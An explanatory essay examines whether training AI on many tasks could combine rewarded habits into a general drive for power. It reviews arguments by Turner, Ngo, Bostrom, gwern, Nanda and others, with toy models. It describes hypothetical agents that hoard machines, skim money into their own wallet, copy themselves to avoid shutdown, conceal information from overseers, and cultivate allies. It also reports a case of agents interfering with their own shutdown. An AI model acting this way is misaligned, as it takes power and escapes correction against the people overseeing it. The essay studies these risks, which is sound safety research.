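# Whether training AI on many different tasks builds a general drive for power out of separately rewarded habits

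## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error. The AI attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind good scores more likely. Developers of leading AI systems train a single system on many varied tasks, each with its own score, a practice called diverse task training. This worries some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Gaining resources, staying in operation and gaining influence help with many tasks. An AI that learned each of these habits separately, on different tasks, might end up seeking power in general, although no developer rewarded it for that.

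Suppose a company trains one agent, meaning an AI that acts on its own over many steps, on three tasks. The first is software repair, where the agent earns a point if the repaired program passes its tests. Test runs sometimes crash the machine, so the agent scores more often when it reserves a spare one beforehand. The second is a trading simulation that covers one year, with the closing balance as the score. A simulated broker closes any account that falls below a minimum, and an agent that loses its account earns nothing for the rest of the year, so it does better if it always keeps some cash in reserve. The third is a negotiation over a supply contract, where the agent gets better terms if it first wins over the buyer's colleagues.

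After enough training, the agent has three habits, though nobody scored it on power. It takes more computing resources than a job needs, avoids anything that could put it out of action, and builds support among the people around it. The company then gives it a job unlike those that taught it these habits, such as running the office of a small charity. The agent might simply do the job. Or it might reserve machines it doesn't need, guard its own access to the accounts and cultivate allies on the board, using each of these to secure the others.

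Power-seeking consists of resource acquisition, self-preservation and influence-gathering, each of which increases what an agent can bring about later. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, similarly describes power-seeking as an umbrella term for efforts to gain and keep influence over one's environment, including efforts to keep options open.

### What an update strengthens

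Training changes the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action based on what the agent has seen so far. In most current agents the policy is a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A reward is a number that grades what the agent did, and an episode is a group of actions that share a reward. An episode is usually one attempt at one task, though Alex Mallen notes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that the work in several separate transcripts could also share a reward. Language models normally receive one reward at the end of the episode. When an automatic check supplies it, such as a unit test that runs the agent's code and verifies the output, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

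Once the episode is over, the algorithm adjusts the weights. In basic policy-gradient methods, the family from which most of the algorithms for language models descend, the size of the adjustment for an action at step t depends on its return:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The higher an action's return, the more likely the agent becomes to repeat it in similar situations. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, so getting a spare machine that was never used earns as much credit as writing the line of code that fixed the fault.

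Over many attempts, training favors actions that raise the score over actions that make no difference. For example, early in training an agent might reserve a spare machine in 10 of 100 attempts. If 8 of those 10 pass the tests and 45 of the other 90 do, the average score is 0.53, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Algorithms commonly subtract such an average before they update. Attempts with a spare machine then average 0.27 above it, and attempts without one average 0.03 below. The agent becomes more likely to reserve a spare machine, and the probability keeps rising as long as the gap lasts.

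This arithmetic leaves out the agent's reasons for reserving the machine. Several different computations inside the network could have led to that choice. The agent may have estimated that this job was likely to cause a crash. It may have a reflex to reserve a machine before any job, or a general preference for having more than it needs. Or it may have worked out that the tests decide its score and that a spare machine helps with the tests. All of these produce the same action and earn the same reward, and the update strengthens whichever of them were at work. They lead to different actions only when circumstances change, for instance on a job too small to crash anything.

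Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, build a general account on this fact. Their unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns whose behaviour scored well and takes it from the rest. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a grade from a second model. An agent that tries to pass only the correct tests will lose out to one that also satisfies the tests that contain mistakes, because the second agent scores higher. When they attribute a motivation to an AI, they are adopting a model that predicts what it will do, without claiming that anything inside the network has the shape of a desire. The same caution applies to "habit" and "drive".

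Developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing before they apply reinforcement learning. That writing is full of people who save money, fear death and seek allies, so reinforcement learning starts with a network that already contains some version of these ideas. Which of them a given task calls up depends on the model as well as the reward.

### Power as a means and power for its own sake

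An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach something else, whereas a final goal, often called a terminal goal, is something it seeks for its own sake. The essay *Terminal vs instrumental* gives the examples of people opening a car door because they want to drive somewhere and eating chocolate because they enjoy it. If the trip is cancelled, they lose interest in the car door. This suggests a rough test for telling the two apart, since an instrumental goal should lapse when the agent learns that it no longer serves its purpose.

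Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals serve almost any purpose. It goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. His best-known illustration, in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built to play chess. The robot cannot play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standards it should resist being switched off. More matter and energy would let it play more or better chess, so it should acquire them, and it has no built-in reason to avoid harming others in the process.

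Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording. Certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Neither list includes influence over people, which comes more from later writing about power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims that most possible final goals give an agent a "default tendency" to seek power, provided that the agent is instrumentally rational. Others have since put the thesis into theorems about idealised agents, but Fourie wrote in 2025 that the empirical evidence on instrumental goals was still limited.

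Bostrom himself limits the thesis. The reason to survive applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or whose competitors have already taken what was available. And an agent may value its own survival only as a means to its goal, whereas humans often seem to value theirs for its own sake.

Bostrom also objected to the word "drive". Omohundro had used it to mean only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", but to Bostrom it suggested a psychological tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He noted that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. His objection helps distinguish instrumental convergence from the general drive at issue here. In instrumental convergence,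 an agent seeks power because it reasons that power would help it reach some other goal. The general drive is much closer to a psychological tug. It is a tendency to seek power across contexts, including new ones where the task does not call for it. An agent would acquire this tendency through repetition, and could have it without any long-term goal for the power to serve.

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished three ways AI systems might end up with power over people. They might seek it as a means to other goals, seek it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it. The third could happen because people hand power over, or because someone builds a system that accumulates power without having that as its own goal, such as a program that trades shares very well without understanding how its trading affects society. Ngo observed that most of the debate had been about power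 as a means, and that few people had explored power as an end in any depth. He suggested that an AI might come to seek power for its own sake if training had always rewarded it for accumulating resources, because it might take on the goal of amassing as many as possible.

The question of whether separate habits can grow into a drive concerns power sought for its own sake, which can be hard to distinguish from power sought as a means. Ngo gives a human example. Evolution left people with a taste for influence, so it is hard to tell how much of human ambition comes from that taste and how much from reasoning about distant goals. The agent with the spare machine presents the same difficulty. If it works out on each job whether a second machine is worth having, the machine is a means. If it reserves one even for a job it knows is trivial, the machine has become something like an end, as far as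 its behaviour can show. Many cases will fall in between, such as an agent that no longer works out why it reserves the machine but would stop if told the machine had no use.

### Three claims inside one argument

According to the piecemeal argument, training an AI on many different tasks rewards each component of power-seeking separately, on different tasks, and the components can then combine into a general drive for power. The argument contains three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

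First, the training tasks have to reward the component habits. The software task did so because machines crashed and the agent was free to reserve another. But an environment can also be a single sealed container with a fixed budget and a time limit the agent cannot change. Training cannot strengthen an action the agent never gets to take, so an agent that only ever worked in such containers would not learn to hoard machines, however many tasks it trained on.

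Carry-over is the appearance of a rewarded behaviour in contexts where it was never rewarded. An agent that learned to reserve a spare machine for every coding job would show no carry-over if it did nothing comparable when planning a conference. There is some reason to expect varied training to produce carry-over, because training strengthens a computation that helps on many tasks more often than a trick that works on only one. But a comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that models the emergence of reward-seeking in simple formulas, points out that this holds only if strengthening the computation in one environment also strengthens it in the others. Otherwise, training on more tasks may only produce more separate habits.

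Composition is the joining of separately learned behaviours into one pursuit that uses them together. Without it, an agent could reserve more machines than it needs, avoid shutdown and seek allies in every setting, and still have no further goal that these habits serve. That would be wasteful and irritating. It becomes a different kind of problem when the agent combines the habits, for example by running a copy of itself on a spare machine in case someone turns off the original, then persuading a friendly employee to approve the bill.

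The argument needs all three claims to hold, so its probability is the chance that the tasks reward the components, times the chance of carry-over given that they do, times the chance of composition given both. With invented figures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.18. This helps explain how people who agree about the training tasks can disagree widely about the drive. The claims also need different evidence. An inventory of training environments gives evidence about the tasks, but to observe carry-over researchers must put a trained model somewhere unfamiliar, and to test composition they need a setting in which one component could serve another. The claims are not perfectly separate, because varied training might strengthen a single shared computation from the outset, such as a preference for more options over fewer. In that case there would be no separate habits to join.

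Forecasters still treat the outcome as open. The possibilities in AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), a companion to a scenario of near-term AI development, include an agent that ends up with goals that were correlated with reward during training, such as power and resources, and an agent that wants the reinforcement itself. Researchers hold three views. Alex Turner, in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, argues from six premises that AI agents may come to prefer power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have for seeking it. Others think a drive built up in training isn't needed to explain the danger, because a capable planner will seek power whenever power serves its goal, and because training may produce what Mallen calls a fitness-seeker, an AI that aims at reward or at whatever else gets its own behaviour selected. The third view is that training produces a collection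 of separate habits, each of which appears only in contexts like those where it was learned.

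## The view that separately rewarded habits add up to a general drive

The most explicit case for a drive built up in training is the one Alex Turner makes in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. Turner had earlier proved, with colleagues, that optimal agents in a wide class of environments tend to move towards states that give them more power, a result usually read as being about power as a means. Here he is concerned with an agent that comes to want power directly. He gets there in six steps:

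1. People will set up AI systems to be autonomous and reliable, because they want tasks done. This was a forecast about developers, and companies that sell AI agents now do it.
2. The training involved will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks reliably, and will generalise them. Reinforcing them is simply what the algorithm does. How far they generalise is an empirical matter.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power. This is an empirical claim, and anyone with access to a company's training environments could check it.
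4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power. This is empirical too, since an agent that could reserve a spare machine may never try it.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions over and over. This follows from the earlier steps, as long as overseers do not notice the actions and penalise them.
6. The circuits that training has reinforced, meaning the parts of the network that carry out the relevant computations, will probably give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit. This is an empirical claim about the inside of the network, and nobody can read it off the tasks or the scores.

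He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In one published version he calls the last step and the conclusion "likely", and in another he gives them only "a decent chance".

Every step of the argument before the last could be true of an agent with no drive for power. Turner himself points out that an AI that wants to gain power for itself and an AI that wants to "gain power temporarily to complete the assigned task" would take the same actions. Because scoring either the result or the visible steps reinforces both motives, he would like to see feedback that depends on activity inside the network, where the two might differ.

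The last step also conflates whose power it is, the AI's or the user's, with whether the AI wants power as a means or as an end. An agent could keep a private reserve of money only to make later jobs go better, in which case it would hold power for itself but want it as a means. An agent could also enjoy acquiring things as an end in itself and hand all of them to its user. A general drive requires wanting power as an end, whoever ends up holding it.

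Turner clarified what he meant by an "intrinsic" drive after the writer gwern objected that it is no different from ordinary instrumental convergence. According to a reader who paraphrased his reply, the desire for power belongs to the agent as a whole, and the circuits are the machinery that produces it, not small agents with their own desires. They lead the agent to seek power "just 'cuz", rather than because a larger plan calls for it. Another reader restated this as a bias toward seeking too much power, even on a problem where the best strategy needs none, because seeking power works so often. That reader still thought the behaviour sounded instrumental, but researchers could test the restatement by looking for more power-seeking than is useful for the task.

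### How much Turner's conclusion contains

Turner describes a weak and a strong form of the tendency in a story he labels as made up. In the weak form, the AI reserves extra computing power for experiments "just in case", negotiates so aggressively that it damages relationships, and buys slightly more than it needs. It also skims a little of the money it makes for its user into its own Bitcoin wallet. Apart from the skimming, each decision could pass for an honest mistake, and Turner compares the pattern to a statistical bias. In the strong form, the AI copies itself to another computer in case something happens to the original, and explains in its written reasoning that this is the best way to serve the user. Turner compares that explanation to motivated reasoning in humans. The AI might believe it is on its overseer's side, and might even care about people, while continuing to take more.

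He draws two predictions from this, which he expected to apply to AI systems built within three years. The first is that developers will find it easier to steer AI agents towards power than towards other goals. The second is that agents will seek power in situations unlike their training, but without appearing to follow any larger plan for gaining it.

An agent that reserves more machines than it needs, holds on to its access and cultivates allies everywhere would confirm Turner's second prediction even if none of these habits served the others. So, in the terms used here, he predicts carry-over but not composition. His strong form comes closest to composition, because in it the AI spends resources to secure its survival, but that is a single step in an invented example.

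Turner supports the pattern with a parallel from chatbots, which he fits into the same six steps. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and many training tasks involve human ratings, so training reinforces agreement until the chatbot flatters people in general. Chatbots do flatter their users, so this is a good example of repeated reward producing a general tendency. But agreeing with someone is much the same behaviour from one conversation to the next, whereas reserving a machine and befriending a buyer's colleague have little in common on the surface. The parallel therefore gives some support to the idea that a habit spreads to similar new tasks, but much less to the idea that several different habits strengthen one another.

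### Other researchers who reached a similar claim

The idea is older than Turner's essay, though people had mostly mentioned it in passing. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on the danger of power-seeking AI bases its case on AI seeking power as a means to other ends. In a footnote, he allows that an agent might want power intrinsically, for instance because having it went with good performance in training. He credits Ngo with the discussion, then sets the possibility aside. Carlsmith also describes an OpenAI experiment in which training reinforced behavior that was not directly rewarded. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because the team that controlled them tended to win. The agents did this in the same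 game they were trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done elsewhere.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, tie the idea to a general rule about learning. They argue that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes along with reward. Harmful goals can go along with reward if the reward contains consistent mistakes, or if the AI fixes on the mechanism that delivers the reward. They can also do so by accident, when some feature of the environment accompanies success. In one experiment, an agent that needed keys to open chests ended up collecting keys it could not use.

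Training on varied tasks ought to make an AI less likely to learn goals by accident. If keys are useful in one game and useless in the next hundred, training will do little to reinforce a goal of collecting keys. Ngo and colleagues accept this, but they expect some accidental goals to survive, such as acquiring resources. So many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources that this goal could end up "consistently reinforced". On this view, varied training removes goals that are rewarded on only a few tasks and keeps those that are rewarded on nearly all of them.

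An endnote to this passage adds that resources also appear on the standard list of convergent instrumental goals, and that this is no coincidence. A goal that earns reward on many training tasks will probably be useful after training, for roughly the same reasons. Because resources are useful, training tends to reinforce the habit of seeking them, and a planning agent has a reason to seek them too. This makes the argument more plausible but harder to confirm, because habit and planning would lead to the same behaviour wherever resources are useful.

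Training on many tasks also favors goals that developers want. Finishing the job and following instructions go with reward on nearly every task, arguably more reliably than hoarding does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the goals forecast for AI 2027, raises this objection to his own hypothesis about Agent-3, a fictional AI system trained on video games, mathematics, coding, computer use and records of real work. He considers the possibility that Agent-3 might come to hold convergent goals as final goals. It might develop something like curiosity because learning important things is often useful, a drive to accumulate resources because doing so is often useful, and something like boredom because repetitive situations are often traps.

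On this view, the process that produces a drive for resources could also produce harmless drives. Kokotajlo objects to all of them on the grounds that convergent goals are "somewhat specific, compared to all other proxies", where a proxy is anything that went along with reward in training. There were a great many proxies, and it is unclear why the AI would come to pursue resources rather than one of the others. He also asks why the AI would not adopt the goals its developers intended, or some variant of them, since those would have earned high reward too.

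Three forecasters estimated how likely goals of this sort were to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland said 50%, and Thomas Larsen said 80%. The category covers every proxy, including an AI's liking for seeing a score counter go up because it once trained on video games, so these figures don't measure the chance of a drive for power. A commenter on *What goals will AIs have*, an earlier posting of the forecast, thought it unnatural to group proxies with convergent goals. Each forecaster's figures for the different kinds of goal add up to far more than 100%, because an AI can have several goals. All three put the chance of an "if-else" arrangement, in which the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different one in others, at 80% or more. A drive for resources that appeared only in business tasks would count towards both estimates,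 but it would be a habit tied to those tasks, not a general drive. The AI Futures Project, which produces these forecasts, published updates in December 2025 and April 2026 on when advanced AI will arrive, but they did not revise the forecast of its goals.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, restates the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to dispute it. In his summary, an AI trained to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs finds that gaining power helps with all these tasks, and it will "generalize the lesson". It then either has an inherent tendency to seek power or reasons about every task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. Only the inherent tendency is a general drive in the sense used here, but many statements of the argument do not distinguish the two.

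Amodei mainly objects that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat predictions about generalisation fail, especially when training covers millions of environments. This applies directly to Turner's last premise, which is a prediction about generalisation with no experiment behind it. Amodei also thinks the argument assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they first learn to predict. This second objection applies less to Turner, because the AI in his argument needs no long-term goal and may care about people. Amodei still thinks an AI could become power-hungry in another way, by taking on such a personality from fiction or other pretraining text.

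### What separate rewards change

Separate rewards matter to the piecemeal argument because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the agent has tried. Suppose that at the start of training, an agent has a 1% chance each of reserving a spare machine, protecting its own access and winning over an ally in any attempt, and that these chances are independent. If a task gives a reward only when the agent does all three in the same attempt, the chance of reward per attempt is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Over 100,000 attempts, the agent would have about a 10% chance of doing all three together even once, and until it does, there is nothing for training to reinforce.

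Suppose instead that each of the three behaviours is rewarded separately, on its own task. Each appears in about one of every 100 attempts at first, so the agent begins learning almost at once. If training raises each to 50%, and the habits carry over in full and remain independent, the agent will do all three in one of every eight attempts at a new job that allows them. That is 125,000 times as often as at the start, although no task ever rewarded the combination. If a later task rewards the combination, training will have plenty of examples to work with. Animal trainers use the same effect when they teach a complicated trick by rewarding its parts first.

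The strength of this calculation depends on the assumption that the three behaviors are independent. Human writing describes people who do all three at once, so a language model's initial chance of the combination may be far higher than one in a million. An agent that plans could also choose all three together instead of finding them by chance. Both points make separate rewards less necessary. Doing three things in the same attempt is also not the same as composing them, since the spare machine may have nothing to do with the ally. The calculation explains why separate rewards could teach components that a joint reward would almost never reach, but it assumes that what is learned separately carries over, which the argument has to establish.

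### A toy model of carry-over

A small invented model makes it easier to see what carry-over depends on. It is an illustration and no evidence about real AI systems. In each task the agent either takes a power-gaining action or doesn't. The model sets the log-odds of the action, which is the logarithm of the chance of taking it divided by the chance of not taking it. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and log-odds of 3 mean about 95%. For a task i that belongs to component c:

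log-odds = w + u_c + v_{c,i}

There are 30 tasks, 10 for each of the three components (resources, self-preservation and influence), and all of them reward the action equally. All tasks share the weight w, each component has its own weight u, and each task has its own weight v. Every weight starts at 0 and has the same learning rate.

Whenever training rewards the action on a task, it raises every contributing weight by the same amount. Over one pass through the tasks, w therefore receives 30 increases, each u receives 10 and each v receives 1. Because the tasks are all alike, their probabilities stay equal and the weights grow in the ratio 30:10:1. If training stops when each v is 0.1, each u is 1 and w is 3. The log-odds on a trained task are then 4.1, and the agent takes the action about 98% of the time.

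If this agent faces a new task from a familiar component, such as an unfamiliar kind of job where it could acquire resources, the task weight is 0 but w and u still apply. The agent therefore has 40/41 of the trained log-odds. If it faces a task from a fourth component that training never rewarded, such as concealing information from its overseers, only w applies, and it has 30/41 of the trained log-odds. With the numbers above, it would conceal information about 95% of the time.

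That result comes entirely from w. If the model has no shared weight, the agent still carries its habits to new tasks within each component, but nothing carries over to a fourth component. Between these extremes, the result depends on how strongly the network treats the components as the same thing. Suppose each task activates the shared part of the network at a tenth of full strength. This tenfold reduction applies both when training adjusts w and when w influences the action, so the effective ratio falls from 30:10:1 to 0.3:10:1. Less than 3% then carries over to the fourth component.

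| Version of the model | Share inherited by a new task in a familiar component | Share inherited by a component that training never rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weight at full strength | 98% | 73% |
| Shared weight at a tenth of full strength | 91% | 3% |
| No shared weight | 91% | 0% |
| Shared weight at full strength, but half the tasks in each component penalise the action | 0% | 0% |

The last row holds because penalties cancel rewards. When 5 of the 10 tasks in each component reward the action and 5 penalise it by the same amount, the pushes on w and on each u add up to zero. They keep cancelling during training because the probability of taking the action rises from 50% on the rewarded tasks as fast as it falls on the penalised ones. Only the task weights change, so the agent learns to take the action on the tasks that reward it and avoid it on the rest, and none of this carries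 over to a new task. The penalty can arise without an overseer who disapproves of power, for example when reserving a machine uses up time on a job with a deadline.

Carry-over vanishes only if the rewarding and penalising tasks balance exactly. With 6 rewarding tasks and 4 penalising ones in each component, w begins growing at a fifth of its original speed. With 9 and 1, it begins at four fifths, and the agent learns the penalised task as a local exception by giving it a negative weight. Ngo and colleagues anticipate this in another endnote, where they say that a goal can take hold even when its link with reward is imperfect, and that the policy may learn it together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the link fails. So a few sealed or closely policed environments would do little to prevent a drive if most of the others rewarded power.

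The model makes several assumptions that favour the piecemeal argument. It assumes that a shared weight exists and responds to every component, which is much of what the argument has to prove. It also treats all tasks as equally rewarding, adds their contributions together, and gives the agent no way to notice when an action is useless in its present situation. A capable agent might notice this and reserve a machine only when crashes are likely. Pretraining could favour a shared weight if the network has already learned the idea of a greedy or ambitious person, because a reward for hoarding could then strengthen that whole character. But the reward could equally strengthen the idea of a prudent engineer, who keeps a spare machine and has no interest in office politics.

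### From several habits to one goal

Nothing in the toy model joins the habits together, but Ngo has proposed a process that might. In *Value systematization*, he describes an agent that learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. He considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire far-reaching misaligned goals that would give it a reason to take control.

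In rough outline, the agent with three habits would start by reserving machines, guarding its access and winning people over, each for its own sake. As it got better at reflecting on what it does, it would come to see all three as ways of keeping its options open. The habits would then form a single pursuit, so the agent could give up a machine to keep an ally, or notice ways of gaining options that none of the habits covered. Ngo expects that the values an AI systematises will often be ones that training rewarded, such as curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling, and he calls these convergent final goals. Fear of death may be a human example of this kind of systematising. Children are scared of many separate things before they understand death, and later come to understand a number of those fears as fears of dying.

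But the same habits fit more than one description. Keeping the spare machine, the protected account and the friendly colleague fits both "keep your options open" and "do whatever gets this job finished". An agent that settled on the second description would drop the spare machine when the job no longer needed it. Both descriptions are short and fit the training record, so simplicity alone does not decide between them. The outcome would depend on which idea the network already represents more readily. A theory of systematisation that left this out would predict a drive for power and a devoted assistant equally well.

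### Human parallels

People sometimes come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. John Stuart Mill's main example in *Utilitarianism* (1861) was money. It is worth having only for what it buys, yet some people end up wanting to possess it more than to spend it. Mill said the same of power and fame. He thought their strongest natural attraction was that they help us get other things we want, and that the constant association with those things makes people desire power and fame directly. His account is close to the piecemeal argument, with human experience in place of training tasks.

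In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called the general phenomenon "functional autonomy", meaning that a motive can outlive the purpose it first served. One of his examples was a former sailor who misses the sea long after he has stopped earning his living on it. Another was a skilled worker who insists on careful work even when neither his pay nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport observed this pattern in adults and left open much of how it comes about in the brain.

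The pattern is good evidence that a motive can persist after its rewards have ended, so an AI could plausibly go on reserving machines that no longer serve any purpose. It is weaker evidence that a motive can spread into something broader. The sailor who misses the sea does not come to want transport in general or command over ships. A miser's attachment to money often loses him friends and influence, so one component of power-seeking works against another. Mill's cases of power and fame are more helpful, since people who love power tend to pursue it in many forms, though here too evolution may have supplied part of the taste.

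Ngo and colleagues prefer an example that depends on evolution alone. Social approval went along with survival and reproduction among our ancestors, so humans evolved a desire for it. Our ancestors sought approval from a small circle of people, but people now also seek it from millions of strangers, through social media and other means their ancestors lacked, and sometimes from generations not yet born. The goal developed in a narrow setting and expanded to a far larger scale, and an AI's habits would become dangerous if they carried over in this way.

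Natural selection, though, acts on genes over thousands of generations, and the genes build a brain that then does its own learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network itself after each batch of attempts, so it is closer to how people learn within a lifetime. Kokotajlo lists reputation, career achievement, honesty and making the world better among the things people come to value because pursuing them was rewarding. Some of these values encourage ambition and others restrain it. If AI training resembles human learning, it will probably teach restraints as well as desires, and most people keep such a mixture throughout life without one part absorbing the others.

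## The view that planning or reward-seeking makes a built-up drive unnecessary

An agent that plans well could hoard machines, guard its access and win allies without having learned to do these things for their own sake. It would need only a goal and a good idea of what helps to reach it. Some researchers therefore think the piecemeal argument is a complicated explanation for a danger that has simpler ones. A planner might seek power because power helps with its task, because it wants a high score, or because it has a goal that extends far beyond training.

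### Reserves as insurance

gwern's objection to Turner starts from the variety of an AI agent's work. An AI that takes requests from enormous numbers of people, and from other AIs, cannot foresee everything that will go wrong, so it makes sense to keep something in reserve. He compares this to buying insurance or adding checks to new code, which usually turn out to be unnecessary and occasionally save the day. An agent that gave up whenever its hardware failed would be no good for any purpose. So if an agent keeps savings without being able to name a use for them, gwern sees sound judgement, and he thinks the word "intrinsic" adds nothing.

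Some invented figures illustrate when this reasoning holds. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit by reserving a spare machine and 40 units if a job crashes without one. On a risky job, with a 5% chance of a crash, the spare prevents an average loss of 2 units, for a net gain of 1. On a trivial job, with a 0.1% chance, it prevents an average loss of 0.04 units, for a net loss of 0.96. If 80% of jobs are risky, an agent that always reserves a spare gains an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.61 units per job. An agent that first checks which kind of job it has, and reserves a spare only for risky ones, gains 0.8 units minus whatever the check uses up. If the check uses up more than about 0.19 units, the agent does better to skip it and always reserve.

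An agent that doesn't value power for its own sake could therefore reserve machines it doesn't need, without being able to give a reason for any particular one. gwern adds that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. A muscle fires when it receives the signal, and even if this is described as an intrinsic desire to fire, the movement is still a means to something else.

gwern did not understand Turner's reply that the whole agent has the desire, and the exchange ended there. Both of them accept that an agent may gain power by reflex. What they leave unsettled is whether the reflex goes away when it stops being useful, for instance when the user tells the agent that this job cannot crash the machine. An agent that was only insuring itself would then reserve no spare, but one with the bias that the other reader described still would, at least some of the time.

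### Whether Turner's predictions separate the two accounts

gwern thought both of Turner's predictions had already come true, and that ordinary instrumental convergence explained them.

As gwern pointed out, people can easily steer language models in general. This does not quite address Turner's first prediction, that power is an easier target than other goals. Researchers could test that prediction by training an agent on examples of several goals and counting how many each one takes. But a low count for power could have several explanations. Pretraining on stories about ambitious people might have made power an easy theme to bring out, or the agent might already understand how power helps with most things.

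A better test would compare three copies of one model: one with no reinforcement learning, one trained on tasks that reward gaining power, and one trained on similar tasks that do not. If Turner is right, the copy rewarded for gaining power should be easier to steer towards power than the other two, and the difference should not be as large for everything else. If the planning account is right, the two trained copies should respond alike, provided they are equally capable.

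gwern's insurance reflex would also fulfil Turner's second prediction, that agents will seek power in new situations without a visible plan. An agent that always keeps a reserve will keep one in unfamiliar settings and have no particular use in mind. An agent with a secret long-term plan would fulfil the prediction too, because it would hide the plan. gwern is right that neither prediction, as Turner worded it, tells the two accounts apart. To do that, the second would have to specify that the power is of no use to the agent and that the agent knows it.

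### Finding the same reasons again in every session

The same disagreement came up in 2025 in a debate about AI agents that interfere with their own shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced one such case to unclear instructions. In the comments, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, an agent resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its current task. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has left the agent with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results.

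Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, argued that an AI could rediscover in every session that survival and resources help with whatever it is doing, and that this would pose "approximately the same" risk as a built-up drive. He imagined a planner that receives a different goal each time it starts. More power would make nearly all of those goals easier to achieve, so the planner would seek power in session after session, even though no goal or sense of identity lasted from one to the next.

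Multiplying the probabilities of the three claims in the piecemeal argument therefore gives the chance that a drive forms out of separate habits, not the chance that an AI seeks power. Habryka's planner could seek power without any of the three steps. Its training tasks need not have rewarded power, and it has no habits that must carry over. It also doesn't have to learn to combine different kinds of power, since a single plan can use a spare machine, a protected account and a friendly employee.

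Nanda replied that the distinction matters a great deal for what people can do about the danger. If the AI takes its goal from its instructions, the instructions can also limit how it pursues that goal. Developers could tell it that its top priority is never to take any action its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood that action. He regarded an AI that adopts the goal it is given as a powerful and dangerous tool, and an AI with its own goal that lasts across contexts as a dangerous agent.

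Habryka doubted that instructions would be a reliable fix, because an instruction about shutdown would not stop the same AI from, say, reporting its user to the government, and developers cannot list every harmful action that might help with some goal. He also expected AIs to rely more on this kind of reasoning as companies train them on longer tasks. When a commenter asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the interference with shutdown, Nanda thought it would not, because the AI was in a very strange situation and could not tell what the user intended. That weakens the case for his own remedy, because general instructions are most needed in unfamiliar situations.

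Habryka's claim that the risks are about the same seems too strong in some cases. A planner with a new goal in each session has no reason to save up power for the next one, whereas sessions that shared a stored drive could build on one another's gains. A planner also has little to gain from power on a ten-minute task, while a drive for power need not depend on the task's length. The claim is most convincing for long jobs in which the AI has wide permissions.

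### The step from useful to pursued

The planning account also has to assume that agents will pursue power if it would help them reach their goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents from the claim that they will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The degree of power-seeking matters too, since most people want a salary, but few would commit a serious crime for money and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not show this.

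He also reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, which counts against the picture of an AI too literal-minded to see one. It is much weaker evidence about an agent after long training for results, because the model could give the right answer in a conversation without giving anything up.

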